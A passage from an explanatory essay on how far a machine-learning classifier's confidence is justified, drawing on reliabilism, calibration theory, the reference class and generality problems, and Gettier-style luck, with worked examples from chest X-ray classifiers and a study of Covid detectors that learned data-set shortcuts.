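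Dunn therefore measures calibration over the claims that a process has assessed and those it would assess in nearby counterfactual cases. These cases keep the process and the environment's regular patterns, such as the professor's alternation between lies and truth, but vary accidental patterns, such as Jane's place in the queue. If she were in odd and even places equally often, about half of the answers would be true.

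Counterfactual cases can also help justify a forecast when the actual record is poor. Tang describes a forecaster who gives a single forecast and then dies. If the forecast was an 80% chance of rain, the observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the record is miscalibrated. But the forecast may have been as justified as the same forecast from a colleague with a long, well-calibrated record, if the forecaster would have gone on to make the same predictions as the colleague.

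### A credence of 0.7 for everything

In later work, Goldman raised a problem for calibration. If 70% of the claims a person has an opinion about are true, the person can be perfectly calibrated by giving each one a credence of 0.7. Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call this perfect reliability.

Dunn replies with two ways of diagnosing a broken finger. One assigns a credence of 0.7 that the finger is broken whenever it is swollen. The other assigns a swollen finger 0.5 if the pain is slight and 0.9 if it is severe. A doctor tries both on the same 100 patients with swollen fingers.

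| | Patients | Broken fingers | Credence from swelling alone | Credence from swelling and pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight pain | 50 | 25 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Severe pain | 50 | 45 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All | 100 | 70 | | |

Both methods are perfectly calibrated on these patients. Whether both are reliable depends on which frequencies are accidental. Suppose the fracture rate at each level of pain is stable, but the even split between slight and severe pain is a coincidence. In a nearby case, 80 patients might have slight pain and 20 severe pain. Then 40 fingers in the first group and 18 in the second are broken, 58 in total, so a confidence of 0.7 is too high, while the method that considers pain is still calibrated. If the overall rate of 70% is stable too, Dunn counts both methods as perfectly reliable.

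The same reasoning applies to a person who gives 0.7 to everything. If it is a coincidence that 70% of the claims are true, the match will disappear as the person forms new opinions. However, someone who has an opinion on every claim and its negation can stay calibrated by giving 0.5 to all of them, because exactly one claim in each pair is true. Dunn accepts that this is perfectly reliable, but compares it to seeing a tiger approach and believing only that there either is or is not a tiger, which cannot be wrong but is useless.

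According to Dunn, such a person lacks refinement. The method that considers pain has a refinement term of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for swelling alone. Dunn suggests that a doctor who can use both methods would be more justified in considering pain, because doing so takes account of more evidence. Dunn thereby concedes that justification depends on more than reliability.

### Evidence left unused

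Tang concludes that calibration is not enough for justification. Suppose a forecaster knows that it rains on 20% of days and gives that probability every morning without looking at the latest weather data. If the data for Wednesday point strongly to rain, a credence of 0.2 is no longer justified, even though the process that produced it is calibrated.

Tang's own account adapts a theory by William Alston, in which a belief has a ground. The ground consists of those features of the input that the person actually takes into account in forming the belief. A credence of x in a claim is justified if it meets two conditions:

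- The credence rests on a ground that makes the objective probability of the claim approximately x.
- The person has no more inclusive ground that makes this probability clearly different from x.

Someone who seems to see an elephant may be justified in being confident that one is there, but not if they also remember taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a hypothetical frequency, the share of similar cases in which the claim would be true. Actual frequencies would not work for rare events. If the world contained a single coin and somebody tossed it only once, the actual frequency of heads would be 0 or 1, but a credence of 0.5 could still be justified.

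Pettigrew argues in *What is justified credence?* (2018) that the condition about more inclusive grounds gives inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a fair die has landed on 2 or 3. You learn exactly that, while your friend learns separately that the number is less than 4 and that it is greater than 1. Each of you has a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, based only on the die being fair. Your total evidence is the same, and it also makes the probability 0.5. But your friend has an intermediate ground, that the number is less than 4, which makes the probability 1/3, so by Tang's account your credence is justified and your friend's is not.

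Pettigrew's solution separates two kinds of justification. A credence is doxastically justified if it matches the probability given the ground it rests on, and propositionally justified if it matches the probability given all the person's evidence. You and your friend have both kinds, but the forecaster who ignores Wednesday's data has only the doxastic kind.

### Why a match should matter

Pettigrew also argues that Dunn's and Tang's theories, once adjusted, count the same credences as justified. The adjusted version of Dunn's theory defines each process by the ground it responds to, so a process's calibration depends on how often the claim is true in nearby cases with that ground. That frequency is essentially Tang's objective probability.

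This adjustment can change the assessment of a classifier. The classifier that gives sharp and blurred films the same confidence of 0.8 is right more often on the sharp ones. If the two kinds are always equally common, it is perfectly reliable by Dunn's definition. But if the network takes sharpness into account, the 0.8 has a different ground for each kind of film and does not match the success rate for either. Justification then requires calibration within subgroups, as multicalibration does, and the subgroups depend on which features the network responds to.

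Neither theory explains why anyone should want a match between credence and frequency. Credences could match many other quantities, such as the share of people with the same evidence who believe the claim. Pettigrew calls this the connection problem and solves it by treating accuracy as what makes a credence valuable. A credence is justified if no other credence has a noticeably higher expected accuracy given the same ground. If the claim has probability p given that ground, the expected Brier score of a credence x is

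p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The score is lowest, and therefore best, when x = p. The term p(1 − p) is the loss that is unavoidable given the evidence, and (x − p)² is the avoidable loss from responding badly to that evidence. The avoidable loss is zero for the cardinal process and 0.1225 for the cautious blue jay process. Accuracy therefore supports Dunn's ranking of the two, provided we compare each credence with the best one available on the same evidence instead of comparing total scores. The result holds for every continuous score that is strictly proper, meaning that stating the true probability is always the only best choice.

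### Average accuracy over similar worlds

In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor also starts from accuracy but first considers priors, the credences a person has before getting any evidence. Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability and that people should update by conditionalising, which means adopting the credence they previously had in a claim on the supposition that the new evidence is true. Some Bayesians put no further limits on priors. On their view, a person could start out certain that the moon is made of green cheese and rationally remain certain.

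Beddor's remedy requires priors to be accurate on average over relevantly similar worlds. Accuracy here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Suppose there are two such worlds, one rainy and one sunny. Beddor compares credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in rain, and the table adds 0.5.

| Credence in rain | Accuracy in the rainy world | Accuracy in the sunny world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
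| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If it is raining, a credence of 0.9 is much more accurate than one of 0.2, but less reliable. The best credence is always the share of similar worlds in which the claim is true, which here is 0.5.

Its score of 0.75 is well short of perfect, so a fixed high threshold would bring back Dunn's objection that moderate credences could never be fully justified. Beddor suggests setting the threshold at the highest score the person can achieve on the topic. Tang had already criticised a similar idea, using the case of someone who knows that q is false and that p implies q, but cannot work out that p is false. This person's low credence that p is false may come from the best process they can use, but it is still not perfectly justified. On Beddor's account, it can count as justified but short of the ideal.

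Once evidence arrives, Beddor scores the process of updating instead of the resulting credence. Suppose that half the similar worlds are rainy and that a look out of the window is right 90% of the time, whether it suggests rain or not. Someone who looks out and finds that it looks rainy should raise their credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.9. A fixed credence of 0.9 would have an average score of only 0.59 across all the original worlds. But a process that gives 0.9 when it looks rainy and 0.1 when it does not would average 0.91, compared with 0.75 for keeping 0.5. A process counts as available only if it always responds the same way to the same evidence, which rules out being certain of whatever is true.

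The most reliable way to form a degree of confidence is to start from the best prior, which may not be the prior the person has, and conditionalise on the evidence. Under label shift, for example when pneumonia becomes rarer, a classifier may still update correctly on the evidence in an X-ray but start from a prior that is too high for the new population.

### Three classifiers

Three simple classifiers show where the theories differ. The constant program labels every film "healthy" with confidence 0.77. The overconfident classifier is right on 90% of films but always gives a confidence of 0.99. The third gives sharp and blurred films the same confidence of 0.8. That confidence matched its accuracy on a test set that happened to contain equal numbers of each, but usually most of the hospital's films are blurred.

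| | Constant | Overconfident | Calibrated on the test set only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on the test set | 77% | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the relevant cases | 77% | 90% | 68% |
| Squared calibration gap on the relevant cases | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0144 |
| Brier score on the relevant cases | 0.177 | 0.098 | 0.232 |

The theories disagree most about the constant program. Dunn would call it perfectly reliable if the share of healthy patients is stable. By Pettigrew's distinction, its confidence is doxastically justified but, if the film changes the probability, not propositionally justified for anyone who also has the film. Tang's condition about more inclusive grounds leads to the same objection. For Beddor, 0.77 is a good prior, but keeping it after seeing the film is unjustified if a more accurate way of using the film is available. It is debatable whether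 a program that receives a film and ignores it "has" that evidence, but a radiologist who can look at the film clearly does.

Dunn, Tang, Pettigrew and Beddor all have grounds to fault the overconfident classifier's confidence. The classifier is wrong ten times as often as a confidence of 0.99 implies, and lowering its confidence to 0.90 would make that confidence more accurate on the same evidence. With held-out data, its developers could have made this correction. A theory that equated justification with average accuracy would still favour this classifier, because it has the best Brier score of the three.

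All strictly proper scores give the same ideal credence, but they can rank departures from it differently. By the Brier score, the classifier calibrated only on the test set has a larger avoidable loss (0.0144) than the overconfident one (0.0081). Log loss, which penalises confident errors more heavily, reverses the order, with 0.04 for the classifier calibrated only on the test set and 0.14 for the overconfident one. The theories therefore identify the ideal confidence more clearly than they identify which of two flawed confidences is better justified.

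The confidence of the classifier calibrated only on the test set is unjustified under all four theories, because its match with accuracy depends on an accidental mix of test films and each theory includes cases beyond that sample. Dunn includes nearby counterfactual cases, Tang and Pettigrew use hypothetical frequencies, and Beddor averages over similar worlds. All four theories still need a way to decide which cases are relevant.

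Held-out results still matter as evidence, because Dunn regards a process's actual performance as one of the best guides to its reliability. A hospital that has not tested a classifier on its own patients lacks this guide. If the classifier happens to be calibrated there, its confidence is reasonable by Ramsey's standard, although nobody knows it. Doctors who rely on it without any evidence that it works on their patients are in much the same position as Norman.

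## Which cases a classifier must be reliable on

An 84-year-old woman comes to the second hospital with a cough. Her chest X-ray is sharp, and the classifier labels it pneumonia with confidence 0.9. Her doctor has the confirmed diagnoses for 1,200 earlier films that received the same label and confidence. The classifier's accuracy depends on which of these films the doctor counts.

| Earlier films with confidence 0.9 | Films | Correct | Accuracy |
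|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Second hospital | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Patients over 80, both hospitals | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| Sharp films, both hospitals | 800 | 760 | 95% |

The developers calibrated the classifier at the first hospital, but the patient belongs to the other three groups. Like a distribution shift, moving from one row to another changes the set of cases but not the classifier. If reliability justifies a confidence of 0.9, the doctor has to know which cases the classifier must be reliable on.

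### One patient, several success rates

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because the probability of a claim can change with how one classifies the case. Many regard it as a flaw in frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, have versions of the same problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about judgments of individual cases. The doctor can call the 0.9 a degree of belief, but still has to decide which frequency to base it on.

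A very narrow class can contain too few films to show whether the classifier is reliable on it. Suppose only three of the earlier films are sharp, from the second hospital and from patients over 80, and the classifier was right on all three. A classifier that is right half the time would get all three right with a probability of one in eight, so the perfect record is weak evidence of reliability. A class that contains only the patient's own film has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, and the doctor does not know which.

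Accuracy in the wider classes does not determine accuracy in the narrower ones. Suppose 60 of the films are sharp and come from patients over 80. The sharp films include 40 errors, and the table is consistent with all or none of them being among those 60, so accuracy on the 60 could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Hans Reichenbach, who discussed the problem in 1949, held that in such cases one cannot draw an inference without more data on the overlap.

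*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistics cannot solve the reference class problem for one person but can reduce it for predictions about many people. For example, suppose two classifiers give the same 1,000 patients average pneumonia probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Whatever the true share of pneumonia is, at least one average is off by 0.15 or more, and the diagnoses show which. Shifting each of that classifier's probabilities to correct the error in its average lowers its Brier score on these patients by at least 0.15², or 0.0225. But this requires diagnoses from the population in question, and, as with multicalibration, no finite amount of data is enough for every possible way of dividing the patients.

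### Types of process

Reliabilists face a parallel difficulty, the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that a maple is there. The process that caused this belief happens only once, so only a type of process can be reliable. But the process belongs to endlessly many types. For example, Smith is forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. People are generally bad at the last of these, although the obstruction here is a pane of glass. Until reliabilists specify which type matters, their theory has no implications about whether Smith's belief is justified.

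The doctor's belief is equally hard to assign to one type. It comes from trusting the classifier, but also from trusting it about a sharp film and from trusting it about a patient over 80. Conee and Feldman require a principled rule for choosing the type, since anyone can pick types case by case to match their intuitions. The rule must also give plausible verdicts, and it must not indirectly bring in another standard, for example by making "belief based on adequate evidence" one of the types. They think the prospects for such a rule are "worse than bleak".

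Juan Comesaña proposes defining the type by the evidence the person bases the belief on. A doctor who sees only the classifier's output has the same evidence for every film labelled as pneumonia with confidence 0.9, so all 1,200 films fall under one type. If the doctor also considers the patient's age, the type is narrower. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that the proposal fails and makes reliabilism give wrong verdicts in new cases. Another proposal divides the type by every factor that affects reliability. Critics reply that the division would continue until each type contained only true beliefs or only false ones, so every true belief would be justified. An overview in the philosophy archive PhilArchive leaves open whether any published response is satisfactory.

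Bishop argues that all plausible theories of justification face the problem, because anyone who defends a belief by citing a method's reliability has to explain why that figure is the relevant one. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that only process reliabilism and a few similar views face it. Even if Conee is right about theories of justification, a doctor who defends a diagnosis by citing the first hospital's 90% needs a reason for not citing the 70%.

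### Reliability near the input

Conee and Feldman note that reliabilists must choose both a process type and the situations in which it has to work. Buijsman concentrates on the second choice, requiring reliability only across cases similar to the one at hand. The process type stays broad and covers everyone who simply believes the classifier.

Buijsman starts by rejecting the view that a classifier must be reliable on all possible inputs. By that standard, almost no classifier would be reliable, and nobody could get a justified belief from one. Most possible images are meaningless static, which many classifiers would label anyway. Classifiers also fail on realistic pictures. In one test that Buijsman cites, an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses, for example mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

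Buijsman argues that counting only typical inputs does not work either. One program that classified faces by gender was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65% of the time for the group on which it was least accurate. People used it on the whole population, so its typical inputs included both groups, and averaging over them would make its answers about white men seem less reliable than they were. Buijsman considers those answers justified because the program was trained mainly on such faces and its accuracy on them was not accidental.

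The proposed range therefore contains only inputs that differ from the actual one in small and plausible ways. It is also limited to similar contents, which for a label of pneumonia means similar films that the classifier labels as pneumonia and similar films in which it misses pneumonia. The range must still be large enough to reveal a faulty method. Someone who adds the numbers when asked to multiply them gets 2 × 2 right, so the range must include a case such as 2 × 3, which they get wrong.

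For the 84-year-old patient, the relevant films are sharp ones of similar chests from either hospital. Neither the 90% nor the 80% applies, because a film's origin matters only if it changes how the film looks. This is a weakness of the proposal, because similarity can select the films but does not determine how many of the patients they show are ill. In the earlier example, the two worlds had the same films, with the same distances between them, but a shadow was much stronger evidence of pneumonia in one world than in the other. Buijsman could count as plausible only what is likely at the patient's own hospital, but that would bring back the circumstances of use, which the proposal was meant to leave out.

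### Normal circumstances

Peter Graham judges a process's reliability by how it performs in the circumstances where it acquired its function. For example, young birds may recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak. This method works in the nest, and failing on painted cardboard in a laboratory does not make it less reliable.

A classifier acquires its function in training, so its normal circumstances would be films like those from the first hospital. The relevant accuracy for the patient would then be 90%, even though the training cases may have included few people her age. Buijsman objects that training data often omit cases that everyone considers normal. For example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made one program read it as a speed limit sign.

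Another standard is to count the cases the designers intended the classifier to handle. If they meant it for every hospital, its results at the second hospital count too. But designers can be too ambitious, or can build a system that does more than they intended. It would also be odd if a change in their plans altered how much confidence the patient's film warrants.

### Reliability over time

Accuracy also varies over time. In *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, Frise (2017) points out that reliabilists rarely specify the period over which they measure it, and proposes five possible rules for choosing one. Suppose a hospital's classifier makes 1,000 predictions a year and is right on 90% of them for two years. The hospital then adopts stricter diagnostic criteria, and accuracy falls to 60% in each of the next three years. A patient arrives at the end of the third year. In this example,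 "reliable" means right at least 75% of the time.

| Rule | Predictions that count | Accuracy | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | All so far | 80% | Yes |
| Proximate | Those made at about the same time | 60% | No |
| Period | Those in a fixed window, here the first two years | 90% | Yes |
| Opportune | All up to a fixed date, here the end of year five | 72% | No |
| Enduring | All up to any date, past or future | Falls to 72% | No |

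Under the enduring rule, the classifier was already unreliable in its first year, because of errors it had yet to make.

Frise rejects all five rules, partly because a single case can make too much difference. If the threshold were 80%, the historical record of 2,400 correct predictions in 3,000 would just meet it, and one more error would make every belief formed in this way unjustified. Frise also objects that some rules would let people learn about the future by reasoning alone. Suppose perception justifies beliefs and must be accurate over all of history to do so. Then most of humanity will never live in machines that simulate a false reality, which nobody can know just by reasoning. Frise concludes that theories of justification should avoid reliability conditions.

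The objection about single cases is weaker when we are justifying a degree of confidence. One more error lowers the accuracy from 80% to 79.97%, so the justified confidence barely changes. Choosing the period remains a problem. The proximate rule suits the patient best because it counts predictions that doctors checked against the current diagnostic criteria. But as Frise points out, the rule would also let guessing justify beliefs during any period in which guesses happened to be right.

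### What survives a change in class frequencies

Even for a fixed set of cases, reliability can mean several things, and *Dimensional Reliabilism* (Palermos, 2023) distinguishes four. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative labels that are correct. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it labels negative. The table applies these measures to the earlier classifier, which flags 90% of pneumonia films and 20% of healthy ones.

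| | Half of patients have pneumonia | One in ten has pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 82% | 33% |
| Negative predictive value | 89% | 99% |

Recall and specificity stay the same under label shift, as do all error rates calculated within one true class. Precision and negative predictive value change because they combine examples from different classes.

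Palermos argues that the right measure depends on what a person wants to know. A collector deciding whether to buy one supposed Picasso needs precision, while a collector who wants every Picasso also needs recall. Rabbits flee from many harmless things, so their sense of danger has low precision, but its high recall keeps them alive. A public health service trying to find most cases of an infection also needs high recall.

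The doctor wants to know whether this patient has pneumonia, which is a question about precision. The measures that stay the same under label shift are not enough to determine precision on their own. The doctor also needs to know how common pneumonia is at the second hospital, and can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the precision there.

Recall can change too if the mix of patients within a class changes. Palermos cites studies in which two rapid COVID-19 tests found only 40% and 71% of infected people without symptoms. If a test finds a larger share of infected people with symptoms, its recall depends on what share of infected people have symptoms. If the X-ray classifier misses a larger share of pneumonia cases in the elderly, its recall will be lower at a hospital with older patients.

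### A shift that nobody could see

Reliabilism has an awkward consequence when a shift is undetectable. In the earlier example, two new hospitals had the same films, but 80% of patients with a shadow had pneumonia at one and 17% at the other. A doctor at each would see the same films and outputs, and the same test record from the original hospital. If both have a confidence of 0.8 that a patient with a shadow has pneumonia, only the doctor at the hospital with the 80% rate is justified by the reliabilist standard.

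This is a small version of the new evil demon problem, which Frise traces to a 1984 paper by Cohen. In that problem, someone has a mental life exactly like yours, but a demon deceives them about almost everything. Their perception is unreliable, yet it seems wrong to say their beliefs are less justified than yours.

Goldman has suggested judging a process by its reliability in the actual world, even when the believer lives in a world where a demon deceives them. This makes the deceived believer's perceptual beliefs justified, but it does not help the doctor, because both hospitals could exist in the actual world. A similar solution would judge the classifier everywhere by its record at the first hospital, but then no shift could make its confidence unjustified, which is hard to accept.

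Another reply separates justification from blame. The doctor at the hospital where 17% is correct responded sensibly to the evidence and is not at fault, but a confidence of 0.8 is still unjustified. This fits what people want to know after a bad diagnosis, which is both whether the confidence had support and whether the doctor was at fault.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, note that people can be culpable despite their ignorance if they neglected an inquiry that would have removed it. A few diagnoses would usually distinguish the two hospitals, because about eight of ten patients with a shadow would have pneumonia at one hospital and about two of ten at the other. A hospital that could have confirmed ten diagnoses but didn't has a weaker excuse than one that had no way to confirm them.

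### What a test record supports

Most doctors do not have a table of accuracy by age and hospital. They may know only that a classifier did well in tests and that other hospitals use it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán defends computational reliabilism, a theory of what such evidence can support. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, and the person does not need to understand how it works. Durán takes reliability to be a tendency to give true outputs, not just a record of having done so.

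The evidence for this tendency comes from three types of what Durán calls "reliability indicators". Some concern technical performance, such as error rates and how well the algorithm tolerates a change of domain. Others concern how well the algorithm incorporates scientific knowledge and expertise. The rest are social, such as whether other researchers have debated the algorithm and replicated its results.

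Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. They reported an AUROC of 0.954. Durán argues that the network's outputs are unjustified despite this performance, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only facial features.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had been successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgments of local doctors. This disagreement shows that acceptance in one country was poor evidence about others, though it does not prove that the system was wrong. The reference class problem therefore applies to the indicators too. An expert's endorsement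 supports the patient's diagnosis only if the expert had patients like her in mind.

Grote and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a history of use and the trust of experts are good evidence only where people already have sound standards for using a classifier. But classifiers can unsettle those standards, and people still dispute, for example, how much weight judges should give to computed risk scores. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding of a classifier's reliability that it is meant to provide. The objection is strongest against the social indicators, because a test on 200 diagnosed patients from the second hospital is informative whether or not anyone there trusts the classifier yet.

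Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people who rely on opaque models are implicitly reliabilists. They think reliability can justify a belief, but warn that anyone who takes this view must watch for drift in the population and check periodically that the model still fits the people it serves. They also argue that reliability does not provide moral justification. When a decision has serious consequences, the people it affects must be able to contest it, and somebody must be accountable. On this view, a hospital would not be entitled to act on a classifier's label without any possibility of challenge, even if the classifier were 95% accurate on exactly the right cases.

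### Errors that no human would make

Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that any count of errors fully measures justification. They discuss the philosopher Paul Humphreys's example of Roger, who is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube but then calls a cube a hippopotamus. This single mistake damages confidence in Roger far more than an ordinary one would. Neural networks make similar mistakes, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs call strange errors. These result from changes to the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and they look radically wrong to anyone who knows the right answer.

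In Rathkopf and Heinrichs's main example, an oncologist judges that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and an AI system judges that she is not. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the system in 990. A simple reliabilist would say the system's judgment is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think these success rates are not enough to decide this, because people know from experience what human mistakes are like but don't know what the system's mistakes are like.

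The error counts are stronger evidence than this suggests if both records cover the same patients and those patients resemble the new one. The oncologist made 50 errors and the system made 10, so they disagreed on between 40 and 60 patients, depending on how many errors they shared. The system was right in at least 83% of those disagreements. The system's strange errors are already counted among its 10, so they are a further reason to prefer the oncologist only if they also do more harm.

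Strange errors matter more after a distribution shift. People tend to make errors on cases that look difficult, so a colleague can often guess where an oncologist's past accuracy stops being a good guide to how she will do on new cases. Nobody can yet make that guess for a network, because the changes that cause strange errors look harmless to people.

Humphreys suggests accepting a model only if every output is within a fixed distance of the truth, measured by how similar scientists judge the two to be. Rathkopf and Heinrichs answer that no finite test could establish this for all inputs. The rule might also exclude accurate models in favour of less accurate ones with more familiar errors.

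### The best method available

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, argue that nobody can justify the step from a test set to new surroundings by showing that the step is reliable. Developers can measure how well a classifier generalises from training films to test films, but they have to infer that it will do as well at the next hospital. Defending this inference by pointing to past successes is circular, because those successes are evidence only if future hospitals resemble past ones, which is what the developers were trying to show. David Hume called attention to this difficulty, now known as the problem of induction. Training on several populations and keeping only the relationships that hold in all of them does not solve the problem, since people still have to assume that these relationships will hold in the next population.

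What people can justify, Spelda and Stritecky argue, is a claim of optimality, which they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Instead of showing that a method will succeed, Schurz shows how to do nearly as well as the best method available. The procedure averages the predictions of m competing methods after n rounds, giving each method the weight

e^(η × total past success), with η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)).

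Each round adds between 0 and 1 to a method's total success. Suppose two classifiers have totals of 90 and 80 after 100 patients. Then η is about 0.23, and the better classifier gets 91% of the weight. If the better classifier puts a new patient's probability of pneumonia at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.3, the combined probability is 0.85.

For suitable measures of loss, the procedure's average success falls short of the best method's by at most

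1.78 × √(ln m / n).

With ten methods, the bound is 0.085 after 1,000 patients and 0.027 after 10,000. It holds no matter how the population changes.

The guarantee is only relative to the best available classifier. If that classifier is right on 60% of films, the procedure may do little better, and the bound does not determine how much confidence its answer on a particular film warrants. The weights also depend on confirmed outcomes. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that records of past success are less useful where people cannot check the truth, or where adversaries keep changing the data. People must then rely on what they know about their own surroundings.

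How much this matters to the doctor depends on what justification requires. Hume's problem applies equally to drug trials, and few people conclude that trials justify nothing. Goldman's reliabilism requires that a process be reliable, not that anyone prove it is. An inference from a test set to a new hospital is then justified if inferences of that type usually succeed. This brings back the generality problem, because inferences between neighbouring hospitals with the same scanner may succeed far more often than inferences from any test set to any place of use. In the patient's case, the 200 diagnoses from the second hospital provide a direct check, and they show that the first hospital's 90% was too high for the second.

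## Correct answers that are right by luck

A classifier's correct answer about a patient can be right by luck, even if the classifier is reliable on similar patients. Since the 1960s, philosophers have used lucky true beliefs to work out what knowledge requires. Their work is relevant to classifiers because a doctor who accepts a label without further tests treats it as something she knows.

### Justified true beliefs that are not knowledge

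Until 1963, most epistemologists thought that knowing something meant having a justified true belief. Gettier (1963) challenged this definition with two examples in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but it is true because of coins he never counted, so he does not know it.

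A stopped clock is a simpler example. Someone sees a clock that reads 8:14 and reasonably believes it. The clock stopped long ago, but the time happens to be 8:14.

Even if justification is based on reliability, a justified belief can still be true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a case by William Harper in which Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford. Smith was there when Jones bought the car and rode in it that morning. At noon a bomb destroys the car, and at the same moment Jones wins another Ford in a lottery. An hour later, Smith's belief still comes from a reliable process, but it is true only because of the lottery.

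Some luck is compatible with knowledge. If a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and a teller recognises him as the bank's president, she is lucky to have the evidence, but she knows who the robber is. Mylan Engel calls this evidential luck. He argues that only veritic luck rules out knowledge, where it is a matter of chance, given the person's evidence, that their belief is true. By that standard, doctors can learn diagnoses from an excellent classifier even if their hospital chose it by chance.

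### Fake barns and the safety condition

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn in plain view. Without knowing it, he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Most people would say Henry knows he sees a barn until they hear about the facades. Goldman explains this by arguing that knowing something requires being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. A facade could have stood there even in an ordinary district, but the facades nearby make that possibility relevant.

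Henry's eyesight is as good as ever, so his luck comes from his environment. Someone who correctly guesses the top card of a shuffled deck is lucky because of their method, since guessing would be a bad method in any environment.

The safety condition, which is unrelated to AI safety, is meant to exclude both kinds of luck. It requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended versions of it. Philosophers express it in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have been, some closer to the actual world than others. A belief is safe in the strong version if it is true in all the nearby worlds where the person holds it, and in the weak version if it is true in the overwhelming majority of them. The belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe because the person could easily have looked a minute later. Henry's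 belief is unsafe because he could easily have been looking at a facade.

### Vandenburgh's argument

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) accepts that a reliable classifier can justify belief in its outputs but argues that trusting it, in the sense of treating its output as sufficient for belief, requires more. Many philosophers hold that people should believe something, act on it or stop inquiring into it only if they know it. If they are right, a classifier deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Knowledge requires safety, which means that the belief could not easily have been false, but a reliable classifier can give a correct output that could easily have been wrong.

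The premise that reasonable action requires knowledge is open to doubt. A doctor may reasonably isolate a patient who has a 95% chance of Covid without knowing that she has it, because a needless isolation does little harm. Chow's rule for abstaining likewise requires only probabilities and losses. The argument is more convincing for decisions that people think a high probability alone cannot justify, such as finding someone liable in court.

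### A Covid detector that recognised data sets

Vandenburgh's main example of luck inside the process comes from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect Covid in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken their Covid X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another, so a network could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this worst-case confounding.

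DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on two collections of X-rays. The first combined 408 X-rays from publications and websites, mostly of Covid patients, with 112,120 from one US hospital taken for other reasons. The second was meant to be less confounded, because all its X-rays came from Spain's Valencia region. It had 1,596 X-rays of Covid patients from several hospitals and 96,270 other X-rays from a single hospital.

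DeGrave and colleagues found that both sets of networks had an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out films from their own collection, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on films from the other collection. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. The gap persisted when the researchers counted films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid, so a difference in how the collections defined Covid did not explain it.

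To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a film that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or the corners of the image. The researchers then edited some films by hand. The table shows the outputs for three of these edits, converted to probabilities of Covid.

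| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Put the letter from a Covid film on a film without Covid | 0.000001 | 0.498 |
| Put the letter from a film without Covid on a Covid film | 0.99995 | 0.988 |
| Move the shoulders to the top corners of a film without Covid | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

As a control, the researchers moved or swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for each edit, and at most four had a larger effect. With a threshold of 0.5, none of the three edits changes the label, although the first comes very close. The edits are therefore stronger evidence that the confidence was unwarranted than that these labels were unsafe.

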